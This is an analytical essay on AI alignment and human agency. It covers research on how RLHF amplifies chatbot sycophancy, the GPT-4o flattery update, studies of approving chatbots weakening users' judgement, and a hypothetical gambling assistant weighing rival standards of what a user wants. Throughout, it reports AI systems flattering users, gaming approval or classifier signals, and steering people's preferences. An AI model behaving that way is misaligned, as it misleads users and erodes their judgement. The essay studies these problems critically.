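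However, the penalty multiplies what is left of a goal, so it has no effect when nothing is left. A plan that raised nursing to 10 and made the other two goals impossible would score 10, more than a plan that kept all three. A penalty on the size of each loss would avoid this.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the depletion of agency by simulating a person who repeatedly chooses among four options of equal long-run value. When the value she places on each option drifts at random, she keeps using all four. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends the option it rates highest and raises that option's value to her. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but after 10,000 choices she uses only one option.

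Such a small push matters because it is always toward the same option, while random pushes largely cancel out. If each random push moved a value up or down by one point, 10,000 of them would typically leave it about 100 points from where it started. The same number of steady pushes of 0.005 points each would add 50 points, and more if they led her to choose that option more often.

But the researchers programmed the nudge into the simulation, so the system did not learn to influence her by being rewarded for it. The result is therefore closer to the feedback loop that filled a reader's feed with gardening than to the news app's strategy. It supports the claim that persistent, one-sided advice can narrow a person's choices, but not the paper's stronger claim that systems aligned with intent converge on removing human agency.

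Whether systems do this depends on which intent they serve. A system that serves whatever a person intends at each moment has the same incentive as one that maximises Bob's real-time total. A system that carries out a single request, such as booking a flight, and gets no reward from later requests does not have that reason to alter what the person will want next year. Narrowing a person's options is also not always a loss. Someone who gives up smoking or commits to a career has fewer live options, but may have chosen that freely.

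A fixed limit on how far the system could push any option's value was the remedy that worked in the simulation. A comparable rule might stop an assistant from recommending the same kind of holiday every year, or require it to show some alternatives. Such a rule seems more practical than the full agency score, which would require forecasting how each action affects many people's future goals. Mitelut and colleagues concede that the full calculation may be intractable, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough guide to what a system must protect.

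They also want AI systems to do more and more of these evaluations, since people can overlook a gradual loss of control. The system would then have to infer which goals are good for a person, which raises all the difficulties of inferring what she wants. If it wrongly decided that the café was a passing interest, it could let that option disappear without counting it as a loss.

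## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' approval?

Developers collect approval of a chatbot's answers from paid raters, who compare answers for RLHF, and from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under replies. Both groups tend to favour agreement, so training on their judgements can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the simulated thumbs-up experiment, researchers designed some users to reward bad behaviour. Real people's preference for agreement may be much milder, but training can magnify even a slight preference.

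### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot the speech she has written for her sister's wedding. One reply calls it wonderful, and another, equally well written, suggests cutting a long story. If raters choose the praise 55% of the time, its reward under the Bradley–Terry formula is higher by about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45.

The developer next trains the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If this training works perfectly, the result is

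new chance of a reply ∝ original chance × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the size of the penalty, unlike the earlier β, which measured how reliably a person chooses. The table shows how the praise changes as the penalty shrinks.

| Penalty (β) | Odds of praise multiply by | New chance if it was 50% | New chance if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
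| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to praise or criticize a speech, and the penalty is 1, it learns to give praise and criticism in the same proportions as the raters preferred them. With a penalty of 0.05, it praises almost everybody's speech, although nearly half the raters preferred the criticism.

Developers can't simply choose a large penalty, because it would reduce the magnification that makes the training useful. Suppose raters pick the more accurate of two replies 60% of the time, which gives accuracy a reward advantage of about 0.4. If the speech is too long and the two rewards simply add up, the honest reply's total reward is now 0.2 higher than that of the praise. A penalty of 0.05 then cuts the chance of praise from 50% to about 2%. Strong training makes the reply with the slightly higher reward almost certain, whether that reply is honest or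 flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions for messages in which a user reveals a false belief. If each reply either endorses the belief or corrects it,

increase in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original model's chance of agreeing, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward / β) over agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement increases only if m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues point out that when the original model is confident of the facts, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the effect practically disappears. The model has to be very confident, however. With the reward gap of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.05, even a 1% chance of agreeing would rise to 36%.

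Training can make a chatbot agree less even if raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine corrections, but 95% prefer a tenth, unusually clear correction to the agreeing reply. The agreeing reply gains 0.2 in each of the first nine comparisons and loses about 2.9 in the tenth, so the reward favours correction on average and light training would make the chatbot agree less. Heavy training can reverse this effect, because a few replies with extremely high rewards can dominate the averages.

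Political balance in the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because a reward model can learn to favour replies that agree with the user, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. Raters may choose the agreeing reply because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button, but they did not test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shifts in the raters' state are another source of bias that training could similarly amplify.

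Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding incorrect suggestions to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

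This is good evidence for the mechanism, though commercial reward models may favour agreement more or less strongly than public ones do. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

The proposed remedy is to subtract just enough reward from replies that endorse a false belief to cancel their advantage. If those replies earned 0.2 more reward, the penalty would be 0.2. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the trained model least, but they have not yet trained a chatbot with it. The method requires software that can recognise agreement, which is often implicit, and a chatbot trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the faults. It also doesn't help with the wedding speech, where the user hasn't made a false claim.

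### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot develops over time.

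OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

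The wedding speech example shows how this could happen even if the reward for flattery did not increase. Accuracy had an advantage of 0.4, which outweighed the 0.2 for praise. If other signals dilute the reward for accuracy to 0.15, praise leads by 0.05. With a penalty of 0.05, the chance of praise rises from about 2% to 73%. These numbers are invented. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much the data contributed.

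Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the model. Users' approval had helped to train the model, so using it again to decide on the release was a poor check on that training.

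By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over personality or honesty problems, even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle changes.

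In the first account, OpenAI instead promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce the reward for a compliment that pleases someone only briefly. But a system trained on long-term satisfaction could also earn reward by changing what satisfies the user, as the news app did with football rumours. OpenAI also planned to let people choose among several default personalities. This would give them more control, but the people most drawn to flattery could choose a personality that flatters them.

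### What agreement does to people

Most early research on sycophancy looked at factual claims. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots approve of what users do. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her but still flatters her.

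The team tested 11 leading models and found that, on average, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate in one comparison was zero. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful behaviour.

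These rates, including the 87% for requests for advice, count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 requests.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people discussed one of their own real conflicts with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference an approving reply made, compared with a disapproving one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

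| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest in the live chats, probably because people already had firm views about their own quarrels, but those chats were the most realistic. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain some of the difference.

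People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In all three experiments they were also more inclined to return with similar questions, by 13% in the live chats and in the experiment that varied the tone. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how they judged the conflict. When people were told that a reply came from an AI system, they trusted it less than one they thought a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

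The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The team had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who felt less need to apologise may have been right. The study also measured intentions after a single conversation, and its American participants may not respond as people elsewhere would.

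In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the agreeable AI"), Lee (2026) describes in detail an experiment by Hall and Hart. The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a popular chatbot on its ordinary settings, a chatbot that validated their views, or one that challenged them. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages, explained their thoughts in more depth and felt they had learned more.

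The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effects as the validating one. This supports Cheng's finding that commercial models lean towards approval without being told to. But Hall and Hart did not check whether anyone made a better decision. Someone may write more because a chatbot has made her think, or because it has annoyed her and she wants to defend herself.

A chatbot's agreement can also harden users' political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. In the first, according to PsyPost, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o, and some of them used a version instructed to validate their views. The third examined whether one-sided facts or personal validation had the greater effect. This distinction matters for design because a chatbot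 could stop complimenting users and still give them only the facts that support their views.

### Liking, wanting and benefiting

A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, and a return visit suggests that she wanted more, but neither shows whether the conversation did her any good. People can also want something they don't like, as when a man keeps checking an app he no longer enjoys. In the conflict experiments, people liked the approving replies and intended to come back, yet were less willing to repair a relationship. If they benefited, it was in some other way, perhaps by feeling less guilty that evening.

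One conversation is too short to tell these things apart, because the pleasure of a new chatbot may fade and any effect on a person's friendships would take time to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk and others, therefore used longer trials with adults in the UK. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user, and first checked with 297 people that the difference was noticeable. They then ran a single-exposure trial with 1,506 people, 86.5% of whom returned a month later, and a repeated-exposure trial, for which 2,028 people signed up.

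Participants preferred chatbots that sought a relationship moderately to the one that sought it most strongly. After a month of use, they showed signs of still wanting the chatbot, but it had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. In this trial, wanting the chatbot was therefore a poor guide to benefiting from it. However, a month may be too short for some effects to appear, and people who join a study for payment may be less lonely than those who look for an AI companion on their own.

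People can strongly want to return to a chatbot without being addicted to it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. The reviewers describe a wide range of involvement, but the studies did not establish that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or to a distinct behavioural addiction. A man who talks to a chatbot every night may be compulsive or may simply have found it useful, and a developer cannot tell which from the number of visits.

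### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show how a chatbot's agreement affects people, but not how often it misleads them in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, using a privacy-preserving method. According to The Decoder, the conversations took place in a single week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

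Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs about reality and one in 6,000 for distorted actions, which would be about 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample. Rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Even at the low overall rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about 77,000 involving distorted beliefs.

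Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least at first. Training a chatbot on such ratings without correction would reward some of the conversations most likely to weaken people's judgement. This is the clearest sign from real use that approval and benefit can diverge. However, the study assessed the potential for harm from the conversations' content and did not track what users later believed or did. Some people who let Claude decide for them may also have been short of time and happy to delegate.

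Lee reports that in a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8%, or about 80 people, said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbot had merely agreed with what they already wanted to do, or whether they regretted the decision.

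Anthropic later sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and measured sycophancy in those where people sought personal guidance. According to the results quoted in Willison (2026), an automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

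These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for the Reddit posts. Every Reddit poster had behaved badly in the forum's view, so a good adviser would have disagreed each time. Many people who ask Claude for guidance have done nothing wrong, and a conversation about whether to take up running may offer no opportunity for flattery. The 9% also depends on one company's classifier, and flattery may be especially hard to distinguish from respect for someone's faith when the topic is spiritual.

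Long use can make a chatbot more agreeable. Researchers at Penn State and MIT observed 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that stored details about a user can make the chatbot more likely to agree with her or mirror her views. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's remark about memory. It also suggests that tests that use a single message with no history will miss some of the sycophancy that regular users encounter.

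### When warmth helps

Some people want comfort from a chatbot rather than an honest verdict. More than a quarter of American adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026). In the same discussion, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that talking to a caring chatbot makes people feel less lonely, though only temporarily. Even temporary relief may be worth having for someone who is lonely.

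The psychologist Anat Perry worries that such conversations with chatbots lack friction, like a friend telling you to get out of bed or to apologise. She argues that people grow socially and morally through this friction. Her objection is strongest when a chatbot replaces friends, and weaker when someone uses it while nobody else is awake.

Some people also know that they are asking for validation. If a woman says she wants sympathy after a bad day, and no advice, a chatbot that listed her mistakes would serve her badly. However, Dan Jurafsky, senior author on Cheng's study, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware of the flattery but not that it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Participants also rated the approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, so many of them probably would not have said that they were choosing validation.

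A thumbs-up cannot distinguish these cases, because the woman who wanted sympathy and a man who wanted an excuse not to apologise may both give one to nearly identical replies.

A chatbot can, in principle, be warm without being sycophantic. When Cheng and colleagues changed a reply's tone but kept its verdict, the tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were. But training a model to be warmer can change its verdicts too. The University of Oxford (2026) describes a study in which warmer chatbots were more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, particularly when users revealed that they were vulnerable. A developer who trains a model only to be friendlier may therefore need to recheck its factual accuracy.

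Simple changes can reduce sycophancy considerably. A working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Fortune (2026), found less sycophancy when a chatbot turned the user's statement into a question before answering. For example, "I'm right to skip the rehearsal" would become "Should I skip the rehearsal?", which leaves less of an opinion to agree with. In another study that Lee describes, researchers at Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations in which users expressed delusions to eight models. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and adding a self-check before answering raised the reduction to 77%. The researchers did not test the method on real patients.

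Developers can also reduce sycophancy through training. Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic about relationships and generated training examples from them. Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Encouragingly, it also improved in areas that the examples did not cover. But Anthropic made the examples, the models and the measurements, and a model can learn to push back in the ways that a particular classifier recognises.

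Outside researchers have begun to get some access to the same kind of evidence. In a pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for Stanford and Oxford on about 250,000 Claude conversations each, from April and May 2026. The company paid for the work, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the settings. Researchers could use such data to measure how often chatbots flatter people, but they would still have to ask those people whether they were better off a month later.

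## When a person's wants conflict, which should a system serve?

Asking people a month later whether a chatbot left them better off works only if they have a consistent view of what they wanted from it. An imaginary user, Tom, told his AI assistant in March that he had lost £4,000 betting on football and asked it to help him stop. One Saturday in June, he asks it for the odds on that evening's match.

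The rival standards that Gabriel compares would have the assistant do different things.

| Standard | What the assistant goes by | What it does on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Present instruction | Tom's latest message | Gives the odds |
| Revealed preference | Years of Saturday bets | Gives the odds, and next week offers them before he asks |
| Considered preference | What he would choose if calm and well informed | Probably holds the odds back |
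| Interests | His debts, health and family life | Holds the odds back, even if he had never asked for help |
| Shared norms | Rules that people accept for assistants | Depends on the rule |

### Doing what he asks, or what he usually does

The case for obeying the latest message is that Tom is an adult, the money is his, and he can easily check whether the assistant did as he asked. He may not plan to bet. Perhaps he is settling an argument about which team is the favourite.

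But his message in March was an instruction too, so this standard needs a rule for choosing between the two. If the later one always takes priority, nobody can ask an assistant for help resisting temptation, because the help would stop just when they needed it. Gabriel compares literal obedience to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Following Tom's intent instead of his words doesn't solve the problem, since he may fully intend to bet.

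Revealed preference has the advantage of using data a machine already has, and Tom was willing to spend money on his bets. But Gabriel's point that people often choose badly applies especially to a gambler. Gabriel also objects that people have preferences about how others behave. Tom might prefer that his wife never looked at their joint account, and an assistant that counted this preference would help him hide his losses.

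People also adapt their wants to what they think they can get. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities may come to accept having little. If a man bets because he has given up hope of saving for a flat, his bets reflect his low expectations as much as his wants. Past choices are also poor evidence about rare situations. A system can learn almost nothing from a hundred £10 bets about whether Tom would want someone to stop him from betting his rent.

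His request for help was also a choice, so his behaviour is evidence of both wants. A program that only counted his actions would give one request in March far less weight than a hundred bets.

### What is good for him

An assistant that served Tom's interests would not help him harm himself. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about the main ingredients of a good life, such as health, security and relationships, than about which aims are rational. But his list also includes autonomy. Refusing to give Tom the odds would protect his security but limit his autonomy, and the list doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other.

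An act can also be in a person's interest without being right, and Gabriel gives the example of stealing. If Tom could clear his debts by stealing from his employer, an assistant that considered only his interests might have to help. His children's interests matter too, since they live on the same income.

Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that leave people some freedom to direct the system within fixed limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Under this principle, the assistant could give Tom the odds if he was betting his own spending money but perhaps not if he was betting the family's rent, and it may not know which he is betting.

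### A calmer, better-informed Tom

A system that serves Tom's considered preferences leaves him as the judge of his own life but discounts wants that come from haste or ignorance. Gabriel agrees that this would avoid many errors. But he also follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that someone who is fully informed and reasons well can still have any aim, including a harmful one. Tom could know exactly how much money he loses by betting and still think the excitement is worth it.

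Other philosophers, including Immanuel Kant, held that reason also rules out some aims as worthless. The usual example is a person who devotes his life to counting blades of grass. Philosophers disagree about which aims fail this test, so a designer who built it into an assistant would be taking a side in that dispute.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious form of considered preference, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a powerful AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find it far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

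One difficulty is that different ways of idealising a person can give different answers. A version of Tom who had vividly relived every loss would probably refuse the odds, while one who had relived every win in equal detail might ask for them. If he had relived both, he would have all the facts but would still have to decide how much each mattered, and his decision might depend on which he relived last.

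Letting Tom choose the method of idealisation brings back the original conflict. On Monday morning he might trust the version of himself who remembers the losses, and on Saturday night the one who remembers the fun. Letting the idealised Tom choose is circular, because each idealised version could approve of the method that produced it. A designer can hope that most sensible methods agree, and they probably do about staking the rent on a football match, but they may not about a £5 bet with friends.

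### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

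In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and others could choose between a mug and money. The first group's median price for giving up the mug was $7.12, while the second group valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't establish which price is mistaken.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose he acquires Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He now knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which matters more to him, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. His choice still depends on the display, so removing his errors has not uncovered a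 hidden preference.

Tom is probably a better candidate for correction than Joe. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with a far-sighted system and an impulsive one may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail, but they are more sceptical about applying it to everyday inconsistencies. Tom's request for help suggests he is more like the drug users, though a single lapse would be weak evidence.

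They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. If two bookmakers offered Tom the same bet, an assistant could safely assume he wanted the better odds. But no objective ranking shows whether he should bet at all.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose the assistant somehow established that Tom, on reflection, prefers not to bet. It still couldn't determine whether to help if he asked to join a free football prediction league. If he gave up betting to save money, the league is harmless. If he gave it up because he couldn't stop checking scores at dinner, the league may be just as bad.

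Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it, and that a system needs those reasons to extend the preference to new options in a way the person would endorse. They want systems to use richer ideas such as health, honesty and helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate an action.

Standard reward functions are also limited because they score each action only by the situation at that moment. If the description of Saturday's situation includes only the match and Tom's bank balance, giving him the odds earns the same reward whether or not he had asked for help. The designer could add his request to the description, but would have to anticipate that it mattered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about wanting to keep a promise.

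Using a single score also assumes that a person can weigh all their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. The researchers list alternatives to a single score, including one that represents an option's value as a range.

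Suppose a bet is worth 6 points to Tom for fun and 3 for security, and skipping it is worth 2 for fun and 7 for security. If fun has a weight of w and security has a weight of 1 − w, betting scores 3 + 3w and skipping scores 7 − 5w. Betting scores higher when w is above 0.5. If Tom's values narrow w only to between 0.3 and 0.6, betting scores 3.9 to 4.8 and skipping scores 4.0 to 5.5. The ranges overlap, so the program should leave the two options unranked. A program that used the midpoint, 0.45, would rank skipping first and hide how uncertain that ranking was.

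Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against each other where they can, and then acts. The model keeps Tom's enjoyment, his security and his promise to himself distinct, and allows that he may not be able to rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, which may favour his request in March.

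The richer model is harder to learn because the system must infer more from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not provide enough information, and suggest using language models' rough grasp of value words as part of a more structured model. They still see a place for reward functions in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People can usually weigh cost against quality or time against comfort in these tasks, so a single score may be good enough.

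### The standard of a good assistant

They propose instead holding an AI system to norms that suit its role. They argue that RLHF already works this way in practice, because developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what the raters want for themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good general-purpose assistant shouldn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. It should help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It should respect the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It should also consider other people.

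With Tom, the assistant might remind him that he had asked in March for help to stop, and ask whether he still wanted it. It would not assume that his June message cancelled the March one, or that the March one was final. It could also explain what the odds mean. If a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each side of an even contest, a £10 bet returns £19 half the time, so Tom would lose an average of 50p per bet. If he asked the assistant to take his stake from the family's rent money, it would have to consider his wife and children too.

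Tom might reply that he remembers March and still wants the odds. Respecting his autonomy would then favour giving them to him, while putting his deeper values first might favour refusing. The ideal of a good assistant includes both considerations but doesn't rank them. Tom may have learned that he can bet small amounts safely, months of advertising may have worn him down, or he may have decided to live differently. Distinguishing these explanations is as hard as distinguishing teaching from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem.

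They think society should decide collectively what counts as good assistance, with agreement from everyone who has a stake in it. They suggest that judgments about harm should give more weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the effects. For gambling, that would presumably include people who have struggled to stop and their families, but the resulting rule would also apply to someone who enjoys a £5 bet every week.

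People can also disagree about a system's role. Tom might ask for odds from a bookmaker's chatbot, his bank's assistant or an app for people trying to quit gambling, and each could reasonably follow different norms. If the bookmaker alone defined its chatbot's role, it might define a good assistant as one that sells more bets.

### Who decides what he really wants?

An assistant that refuses to tell Tom the odds because betting is "not what you really want" overrides him while claiming to obey him. Infante and colleagues find a similar claim in arguments for nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the leading advocates of nudges, say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". A planner who calls an adult's choice a mistake appears only to be helping him get what he wants, whereas a parent who limits a toddler's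 chocolate openly overrides a real wish.

This makes the decision hard to challenge. Tom can argue with someone who thinks betting is bad for him, but if the assistant's designer claims to know his true wishes, the designer can dismiss any protest as a product of his craving. A company could also infer whichever wishes suit its business. One that sold advertising to bookmakers might conclude that its users, on reflection, wanted to bet in moderation.

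Refusing to give odds to people who seem to have a gambling problem would also produce many errors. Suppose a million people ask an assistant for odds in one week, and 2% of them have a gambling problem. A program that detects 90% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of the others would refuse 18,000 people with a problem and 49,000 without one. Nearly three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. The program would also learn little from these mistakes, because refusing people prevents it from observing what they would have done with the odds.

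Thaler and Sunstein reply that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. Similarly, Tom's assistant must either mention March or not, and either choice could affect what he does. But that doesn't justify refusing him, because a reminder leaves the decision with Tom.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that rational persuasion respects a person's control over his choices, while exploiting flaws in his reasoning does not. Infante and colleagues object that this seems to assume the same inner rational agent, whose will a nudge can bypass. But Tom's claim to decide can rest instead on the fact that he will live with the result.

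### Helping without taking over

The assistant has a better basis for refusing if Tom asked it to refuse. In March he could have told it to give him no odds until September, even if he begged, and to make him wait a day before lifting the rule. On Saturday it would be carrying out his own plan, without having to decide which of his wants reflects his true self. Because the rule would apply only to people who had requested it, it would avoid most of the 49,000 mistaken refusals.

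Tom in June could still object that Tom in March had no right to bind him. The one-day wait helps because an impulse is more likely to pass than a real change of mind. Suppose the two are equally likely when he first asks to lift the rule, and that a fifth of impulses last until the next day, compared with nine tenths of real changes. If he asks again the next day, the probability that he has really changed his mind is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If he has, he misses one evening's betting because of the wait. But without a way out or an end date, the rule could bind him to views he abandoned long ago.

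Tom's actual request in March was vaguer. He asked for help to stop, which could mean encouragement, a record of his spending or a refusal to discuss odds. The assistant should have asked him then, while he was calm, what he wanted it to do if he weakened.

If he never gave such instructions, the assistant could leave odds out of its football summaries unless he switched them on. A user flagged by mistake would lose very little. But a switch that takes one tap offers little protection on a Saturday night, and each step added to it makes the default more like a refusal. Hausman and Welch also regard defaults as paternalistic when they work by pushing people instead of persuading them.

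Tom can't reverse a lost bet as easily as he can a setting, which is a reason for more caution when the stakes are high. But that reason is weaker because he can find the odds on any betting site. A refusal may send him to one, where nobody will remind him of March.

The assistant can also state the conflict by mentioning his earlier request and offering either the odds or help with getting through the evening. If he only wanted to settle an argument about the favourite, he can say so, which he couldn't do if the assistant left the odds out without telling him. But weekly reminders become nagging, and a reminder on a shared screen could reveal his gambling to a colleague.

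If Tom hears the reminder and still wants the odds, what the assistant does should depend largely on what he asked for in March. If he asked it to refuse him, it has good reason to make him wait until Sunday. If he asked only for help, it should probably give him the odds, because refusing would mean trusting its own guess about what he wants over what he has now told it twice.

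## Would a system that stays unsure and asks be safer?

Reminding Tom of what he said in March only makes sense if the assistant treats its inference about what he wants as a guess. A feed or a booking agent usually settles on its best estimate and acts on it. Designers could instead build a machine to serve a goal it cannot observe directly, so it has to keep learning about the goal as it works.

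### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as a game for two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both try to maximise

expected total of γᵗ × R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) over all steps t

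where s is the state of the world, h and m are the person's and the machine's actions, and γ discounts later rewards. θ stands for what she wants, and the machine has only a probability for each possible θ.

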